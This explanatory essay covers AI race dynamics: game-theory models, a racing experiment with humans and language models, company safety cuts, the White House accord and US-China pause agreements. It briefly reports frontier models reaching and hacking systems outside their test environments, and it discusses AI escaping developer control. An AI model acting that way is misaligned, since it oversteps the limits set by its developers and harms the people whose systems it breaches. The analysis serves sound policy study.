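People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the usual argument for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the dilemma in order to reject it, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

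Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good the outcomes would be if humans survive, so suppose the first country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win if both rush.

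| First country's expected value | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country goes slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| First country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 16 = 33 |

The first country should rush if its rival rushes, but it should go slowly if its rival does, even without a treaty, because leading the world isn't worth a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival reasons the same way but believes that it is the safer developer, the situation is a stag hunt. This game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, and who will chase hares instead if they expect the others to leave.

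In a stag hunt, each country still has to trust the other. With these numbers, the first country should go slowly only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush may rush first and cause the rival to do the same.

Small changes turn the example into a prisoner's dilemma. If going slowly lowers the risk of extinction only to 30%, going slowly together is worth 49, and each country prefers to rush even if the other doesn't. The same happens if each country sees almost no value in a world led by its rival. If a shared world is worth the average of a self-led world and a rival-led one, the game is a stag hunt only when the rival-led world is worth more than about 11% of the self-led one. So the type of game depends on how much the extra time would improve safety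 and on how much the rivals fear each other.

Company leaders' public statements don't settle whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since they too prefer a joint pause to a race, but they would break the pause if nobody enforced it.

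### What if companies disagree about the risk?

Almost all of these results assume that the players know how dangerous AI is and agree about it, but in practice they disagree widely. In the example with cut-offs at 10% and 25%, suppose one company believes the hazard is 5% a year and the other believes it is 20%. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The worried company would pace if its rival did too, but it does better by racing against a rival that always races. One optimist is therefore enough to make both race, even if the optimist is wrong. Carlsmith similarly argues that a player who doesn't believe in alignment risks at all wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if someone could enforce it, which makes the game worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

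The models also have few players. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies, but six signed the White House accord, and Chinese developers did not. If a company had five rivals and each had an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five would do so would be 59%, barely above the 57% needed in the two-country example.

Real companies may be less rational than the players in these models, which experiments on racing can partly test. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the cost of development, and so the money a company would save by slowing down. Companies care about more than profit, too. Executives who fear for their own families, or for everyone else's, would accept more delay than the models predict. But other motives favor speed. A company that believes it is the most careful developer has a reason to win the race even if winning earns it nothing, and several companies can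 believe this at the same time.

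## Do people and companies cut safety when they race?

The race models assume that players know the odds and respond to them rationally. Experiments can test how people behave in a simple race, and what AI companies have done so far gives some evidence about the real race.

### A two-player race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied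 players split the prize.

Only winners and tied players faced any danger. Their chance of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race, was

Chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race (the average length) if both players made the same choice every time. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

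| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 10%, choosing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. At 90%, a player who always chooses Unsafe can expect to earn almost nothing.

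Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also asked the players to choose among gambles of varying riskiness, and those choices did not predict who would play Unsafe.

Part of the explanation may be that a player needs only a small lead to win. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. But people chose Unsafe far more often. A winner in the 90% group who chose it in 56% of rounds had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

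The difference between the 10% group and the others is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing their first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality and the pairing of players.

Theory predicts much stronger reactions to risk than people showed. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main version predicts Unsafe play in 99% of rounds at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The model comes close to what people did only when its players often behave at random. This is a reason to doubt the exact hazard levels at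 which companies in the race models switch from racing to pacing.

### Following the rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In the main analysis of 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 67%. Some of this increase may come from pairs that played Unsafe throughout for other reasons. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result was no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

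The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the player's first choice is left out. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

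Pham and colleagues report that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe moves help players win because they are faster, so this difference does not show that winning makes people reckless.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the participants' risk-taking the race caused. Some participants would probably have chosen Unsafe anyway for the extra 1.4 points.

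Companies may be more or less careful than these players. They have months to decide, expert staff and reputations to protect, while the players had two minutes a round and £2 at stake. But a player bore the whole loss from a setback, whereas a company would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, which gives it less reason to be careful.

### The same race with AI players

AI agents do a growing share of the work in AI companies, so how the agents behave in a race could matter too. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Each model tended to stick to one style of play. People varied widely, with about half starting aggressively and then following their rival, and 39% starting cautiously.

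These percentages are weak evidence of how a model would treat safety in real work. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, on the game itself, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore make plausible choices without understanding their consequences.

Instructions could also reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers described its company's executive as someone who takes large gambles, it chose Unsafe in 63% of rounds when leading and 50% when last.

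### What role-playing games can show

In tabletop exercises, people can bargain, make agreements and break them, which the two-button experiment did not allow. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, participants play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises in which participants play senior US security officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis.

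The share of such games that end in catastrophe is a poor guide to the real danger, because it depends on the designers' assumptions. If the rules give an untested system a 50% chance of escaping, about half of the teams that skip testing will lose control of their systems, however realistically they play. The players' decisions are more informative. They can show, for example, whether people who intend to cooperate still fail to agree on inspections.

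But the decisions made in these exercises depend on who is playing and how well they know the game. After one exercise based on the AI Futures Project's scenarios, a participant thought the team playing China could have been much bolder, and wanted to try again. People who join because they already worry about AI may also agree to a pause more quickly than real officials would.

### Why a company might cut safety

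A company may test its models less because it is racing, meaning that it would prefer to test for longer but fears that a rival will get ahead. It may also do so for profit, since a month's delay costs a month of sales even if it has no rivals. Or its staff may believe that the extra tests are unnecessary.

The remedy depends on why a company cuts safety. A rule that binds every company removes the fear of falling behind, but a company that cares mainly about revenue will resist the rule or look for ways around it unless it also has to pay for the harm it causes. A company that thinks the danger is small needs better evidence about the danger.

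Fear and profit are hard to separate in practice, because losing customers to a rival can ruin a company that is at risk of running out of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that many frontier developers are startups with enormous losses. It argues that the race for market dominance and the need to survive both push these companies' precautions against catastrophe below the level that would be best for society.

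### Less time for testing

The clearest reported case of a company cutting safety work to save time is OpenAI's testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers reportedly had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

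These accounts all go back to one press report, not to a company document. The six-month figure comes from OpenAI, but *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that those months covered safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model as well as testing. Comparing six months with a few days therefore exaggerates the cut.

A company can also have good reasons to test faster. Computers can run many of the tests automatically, and a small update to a familiar model may need less checking than a new model. These reasons do not fully explain the report, because its sources also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM writes that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. If they were right, haste explains the faster testing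 better than efficiency does, although some of the sources may have lost an argument inside the company.

According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This too is a press report, and it doesn't show whether the executives were in a hurry or thought the warnings were mistaken.

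Tests before a public release, however long, also miss part of the danger, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *AI Researchers' Views* interviewed researchers about models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

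### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will use. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones.

This clause is the clearest sign in a company's own rules that a rival's behaviour can affect its safety standards. It resembles a strategy from the experiment in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival. That strategy is not reckless, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's four-strategy model it is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90%, because a player who expects to be copied gains less from going first. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could allow them all to lower their standards. The clause permits OpenAI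 to relax its safeguards but does not require it to, so its effect depends on how OpenAI uses it.

The same revision contained a change that had less to do with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Dropping a category of risk saves work, but a company might also drop one because it had come to think the danger was smaller or could be dealt with in other ways.

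In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. A company that paused alone would bear all the disadvantages of pausing while its rivals continued. Such a promise still has some value, since in Gan's model, rivals also slow down somewhat when one company holds back.

Anthropic may have withdrawn its promise to pause because it feared falling behind, because it wanted to reassure investors, or because its leaders sincerely concluded that pausing alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers. Whatever the reason, the decision shows that a voluntary promise to pause may not last until it is needed, since the company that made it can withdraw it.

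### What independent reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on existential threats. In the same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

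A company can get a lower grade for reasons other than haste. Krishan writes that, according to the index, companies reversed their bans on military use. Military contracts do little to speed up the next model, so revenue or politics is a more likely motive. These grades also depend heavily on published policies, and a company could write excellent policies but ignore them under pressure.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. All four developers compete in the same market, so competition alone can't explain the difference. Management, money and beliefs about the danger must account for much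 of it. The test only measured protection against misuse, though, and a model that refuses to help attackers might still escape its developer's control.

### Restraint under competition

Companies have sometimes held their models back. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview open only to "trusted partners". Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked for the limits in both cases. These cases show that companies in a race can accept delay when a government steps in, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

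A developer can release a model in stages without giving up much. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can either release a model to everyone at once or give it first to defenders, the people who protect computer systems. It finds that early access for defenders is the better choice, because they can fix weak points while attackers have only the previous generation of AI. Early access also does little to slow frontier development, since the developer can keep using the model and building the next one.

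The Chinese company Moonshot accepted lower test scores for safety when it removed cyberattack material from the training of a model it released in October 2026. Moonshot was trying to catch up with the American leaders, so its decision does not fit a simple rule that companies take more risks when they are behind. But few ordinary customers need a model that is good at hacking, and the change did not require Moonshot to develop AI more slowly.

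Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety, in what it calls a "race to the top". On this view, a careful company at the frontier shows that safeguards are practical, and customers, staff and regulators then expect the same from its rivals. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard also consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their products.

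Copying can also lower standards. In the experiment, players tended to copy their rival, whether the rival chose Safe or Unsafe. Safeguards are easiest to copy when they are cheap or customers want them, such as better protection against hackers. A long delay is expensive and customers don't see its benefits, so there is much less reason to expect a race to the top in which companies copy one another in slowing down.

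OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did cite safety as a reason for a different kind of delay. Basu reports that in September 2026 he said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This might spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders. But it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement did not mean it would have less money to spend on development.

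### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

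- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

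The first layer covers training as well as release, so it could catch problems in models that the public never sees. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help the better safeguards spread.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

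The reported terms include no limit on speed, so a company could follow all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. If an auditor found a serious fault, fixing it might cause a delay, but the reported terms don't say training must stop in the meantime. The auditors could also help verify a later agreement to slow down, but they would have to share some of what they learn with the company's rivals, which the reported terms don't ask them to do.

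## Would slowing down let a less careful developer win?

If the six American companies that signed the White House accord slowed down, by choice or by law, while developers elsewhere did not, the lead in AI might pass to a developer that takes more risks, or to a government that would use AI to dominate everyone else.

The possibility that a rival finishes first makes slowing down a mistake only if the rival is close enough to overtake the leader, is more dangerous than the leader, and does not slow down too. As an invented example, suppose a leader that races has a 90% chance of finishing first, and its AI then has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader slows down, that risk falls to 20%, but the rival becomes more likely to finish first.

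| What the leader does | Its chance of finishing first | Total risk if the rival's AI is 50% dangerous | Total risk if the rival's AI is 30% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 90% | 32% | 30% |
| Slows and stays well ahead | 80% | 26% | 22% |
| Slows and loses most of its lead | 60% | 32% | 24% |
| Slows and falls behind | 40% | 38% | 26% |

Slowing down against the more dangerous rival lowers the total risk only if the leader keeps at least a 60% chance of finishing first. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader would be if it raced, slowing down lowers the risk even when the leader loses.

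A leader may also dislike the world its rival would build. If it values a rival's success half as much as its own, it can slow down as long as it keeps at least a 74% chance of finishing first. If it places no value on a rival's success, it needs to keep at least a 79% chance, so it can still slow down somewhat if it starts with a comfortable lead.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. Both estimates are judgements, and companies in both countries may have models that outsiders haven't seen.

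The estimates also compare countries, and one American company's lead over another may be much shorter. A company that slows down alone would then lose its lead sooner than a country whose government slows the whole industry.

### Why followers slow down too

If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would take longer to catch up than the present lead suggests, because they make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. They would gradually run out of things to copy and have to rely on their own research.

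Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how the two estimates fit together. In a simple version of the model, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then

Catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Without any copying, the ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind catches up in six months. For catching up to take twelve months, copying has to supply a large part of the follower's progress:

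| Lead when the leader stops | Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 58% |

If the AI Futures Project is right about both numbers, an American slowdown would slow China considerably. But Gan calculates these shares from the project's estimates, so the shares are not independent evidence for the estimates. If Chinese developers rely less on copying than the shares suggest, they would catch up sooner.

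Gan's main model also includes growth in computing power and faster research from better AI. The follower starts six months behind, and its research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. The leader could stay ahead indefinitely while using about 0.9% of its computing power for capability research, instead of the usual 50%. If it used only 0.5%, with a quarter of its computing power going to safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The best common rule for three domestic companies, described earlier, allowed just 0.06% for capability research, and a foreign rival would take about 14 months to overtake companies that obeyed it.

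Better security would give the leader more time. In this model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its access to chips, adds 1.3 months. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. If a company raced to superhuman AI with weak security, China might soon have it too.

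### Burning a lead

Burning a lead means giving up some of an advantage over competitors to spend more time on safety. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model described earlier, recommended keeping this option open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a healthy lead would let the US "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. On this view, the US should move fast now so that it can slow down later, when safety work is most useful.

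A leader can use up its lead only once, and it has to know how large the lead is. In Gan's scenario, the leader can pause for at most 12 months. By then the follower has caught up, and the leader pulls ahead again only because it has four times as many chips as when it stopped. If the leader thought it had 12 months but had only nine, it would resume three months after its rival had overtaken it.

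Gan also calculates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe if the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing. Gan assumes the follower is less careful and accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate. The third column shows how many percentage points of the total come from the follower's AI.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe, if the danger ends when one country finishes | Part from the follower's AI | Chance of catastrophe, if both countries carry on to the end |
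|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 13 | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 10 | 94% |
| Uses 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| Uses 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 64 | 67% |
| Does AI research only with older models | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| Keeps its own monthly hazard under a ceiling | 97% | 47 | 99% |

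In the second column, using up the whole lead cuts the risk by almost two thirds, even against a less careful rival that never slows down. Slowing down even more is worse. A leader that uses only 0.85% of its computing power for capability research finishes in month 47, just as the follower catches up, and by then the follower's AI has been dangerous for a long time.

The last two policies lower the risk when there is no foreign rival, but raise it above the risk from racing when there is one. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff. This lets the follower nearly catch up, so two countries instead of one spend months running very dangerous models. Foreign competition is therefore a much stronger objection to slowing down late than to pausing early.

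The second column holds only if the country that finishes first can protect everyone from the other's AI, which is a large assumption. If it can't, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Winning the race doesn't help much either, because the less careful country still builds the same AI a little later.

If both countries carry on to the end, what the follower knows about safety matters more than who is ahead. If the follower learns about safety at the leader's usual rate, the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause falls from 94% to 62%. If the follower keeps its own slower rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47%. A leader could therefore protect itself from a rival it can't stop by publishing its safety methods, as long as those methods don't also help the rival build stronger AI.

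### Why agreements to pause get harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither has to burn its lead. For the first year this makes surprisingly little difference. A 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. (These figures again assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. Otherwise, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance.)

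The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a scenario with a much longer pause. The US and China reach an agreement in 2029, stop advancing AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

Either country could still cheat by restarting its research in secret, and cheating becomes more tempting as the pause goes on. Suppose the number of chips keeps doubling every six months while both countries pause their research. After two years, a secret project has 16 times as many chips as it would have had at the start, and in Gan's model its own research goes four times as fast. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the follower can close it in 5.7 months instead of 12, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

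Gan combines this with a game between the two governments. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. At that point, a cheater's expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5, the same as the payoff from pausing together. Inspectors have less and less time to catch cheating, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance that high. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between the payoffs from pausing together and racing.

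| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of deterring cheating reaches 1.5 in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter it, but each would rather race. Even before then, both might race because each expects the other to.

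This date depends heavily on invented numbers. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. It lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its research, or if chips double every three months. Limiting chip production would therefore help to preserve a pause.

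Closely matched rivals have the most trouble pausing. A follower six months behind the leader, with equal computing power and no need to copy the leader's work, could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's usual monitoring cost, two such countries could never start a pause that either would keep, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

Agreements might last longer than Gan estimates, because the game counts overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. In the underlying scenario, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

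In another respect, the estimate is optimistic. A 32% chance of being caught may deter a calculating government, but a government that cheats anyway will escape detection 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost far more than either gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the game, governments think a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario the chance is actually 80%, and a leader that knew this would rather let a rival cheat than join the race. In that case, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating at first. After about six months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement would last only until month 10.4.

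### Matched safety research and inspections

The two countries can make an agreement last longer by promising to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and checking that both do it. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the risk assumed in the game raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

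Inspectors would also have to look for chips that a country hasn't declared, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". The project thinks auditors working inside companies are probably enough for domestic rules, but that an international agreement needs stronger tools, such as devices that monitor the data passing between chips. It recommends developing these tools quickly, before anyone needs them.

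Inspections can also reveal secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can see enough of a training run to check it might also see enough to copy it. Gan's game includes only the money and effort that inspections take, not this risk.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power can work forever. As developers find more efficient methods, someone will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

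### Does racing serve the country that wins?

The case for racing depends on how much the winner gains. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the winner's. It grants much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world.

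Even so, the winner bears many of the risks of the race. Its own AI could escape control, and a rival that expects to be dominated might attack first. The paper describes the usual view of the race with payoffs of 3 for each country if neither races and 2 for each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs don't include any risk to the winner. If racing alone carried more than a 25% chance of a catastrophe with a payoff of 0, the lone racer's expected payoff would fall below the 3 it would get if neither country raced, and the game would become a stag hunt.

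Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they don't think China is such an opponent.

Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the US shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The US has even allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. This evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a secret programme would not show up in public behaviour, and Chinese companies could race even if their government did not plan to.

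It is also unclear whether Chinese developers are less careful, as Gan's scenario assumes. Moonshot was cautious about cyberattack material, while two American models had weak safeguards in FAR.AI's test, which suggests that how careful a developer is may depend more on the company than on the country.

Supporters of racing reply that the greatest danger is an authoritarian government gaining a decisive advantage, which it could use to end free elections and control people permanently, at home and abroad. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. On this view, permanently losing freedom might be nearly as bad as losing control of AI. Supporters add that slowing frontier development would hold back safety research.

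Anyone who holds this view has a strong reason to keep a lead, but not necessarily to go as fast as possible. An unaligned superintelligence would not protect democracy, whoever built it. In the example at the start of this section, a leader that put no value on its rival's success could still slow down if it kept a 79% chance of winning.

Aschenbrenner's plan accounts for this by having the US use part of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan relies on China not attacking before the US finishes, and on the American government wanting to use the lead for safety when the time comes. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

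### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump has so far sought to keep the American lead in AI. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

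*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at that summit to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Distrust limits how far such cooperation can go. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists competition and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

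In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow down. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

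Sharing test methods could make the less careful country's AI safer, which lowers the risk considerably in Gan's model. The incident channel would do less to support a pause, because it depends on each government to report its own accidents. A government secretly training a forbidden model would have no reason to use the channel.

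## Can human institutions keep up?

Shared tests and incident reports help only if governments can act on them in time. Even if every AI system did what its developer intended and no rival cheated, people could lose control because events moved faster than their governments, courts and elections, or because they handed decisions to AI in order to keep up.

### The reaction-time argument

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* explains how speed alone could cause humans to lose control. It uses the comparison of a car, which travels some distance before its driver reacts to a danger and more while it brakes. Better brakes shorten only the second distance. People similarly need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI changes technology and society fast enough, they will no longer have that time, and a future they had no part in choosing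 is likely to be bad for them.

Suppose a government needs two years to notice a new use of AI, agree on a rule and put it into force. If the technology changes in some important way every five years, the rule fits it for three years before the next change. If the technology changes every year, it has changed twice by the time the rule takes effect. The government still has all its legal powers, but it is using them on a situation that no longer exists.

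"Speed" in this argument can mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, that new AI systems arrive faster than earlier technologies did, that AI speeds up the invention of other things, such as weapons, or that society changes faster as a result. Slower frontier development would reduce all of these except the first, because a model already in use responds in seconds however long its successor takes to arrive. If an automated weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people need a rule about that weapon, such as a compulsory delay before it fires.

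AI Impacts also lists objections. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival so far, so losing some of it might not be disastrous. The argument also seems to apply to many other technologies, so it needs a reason to expect AI to be unusually fast.

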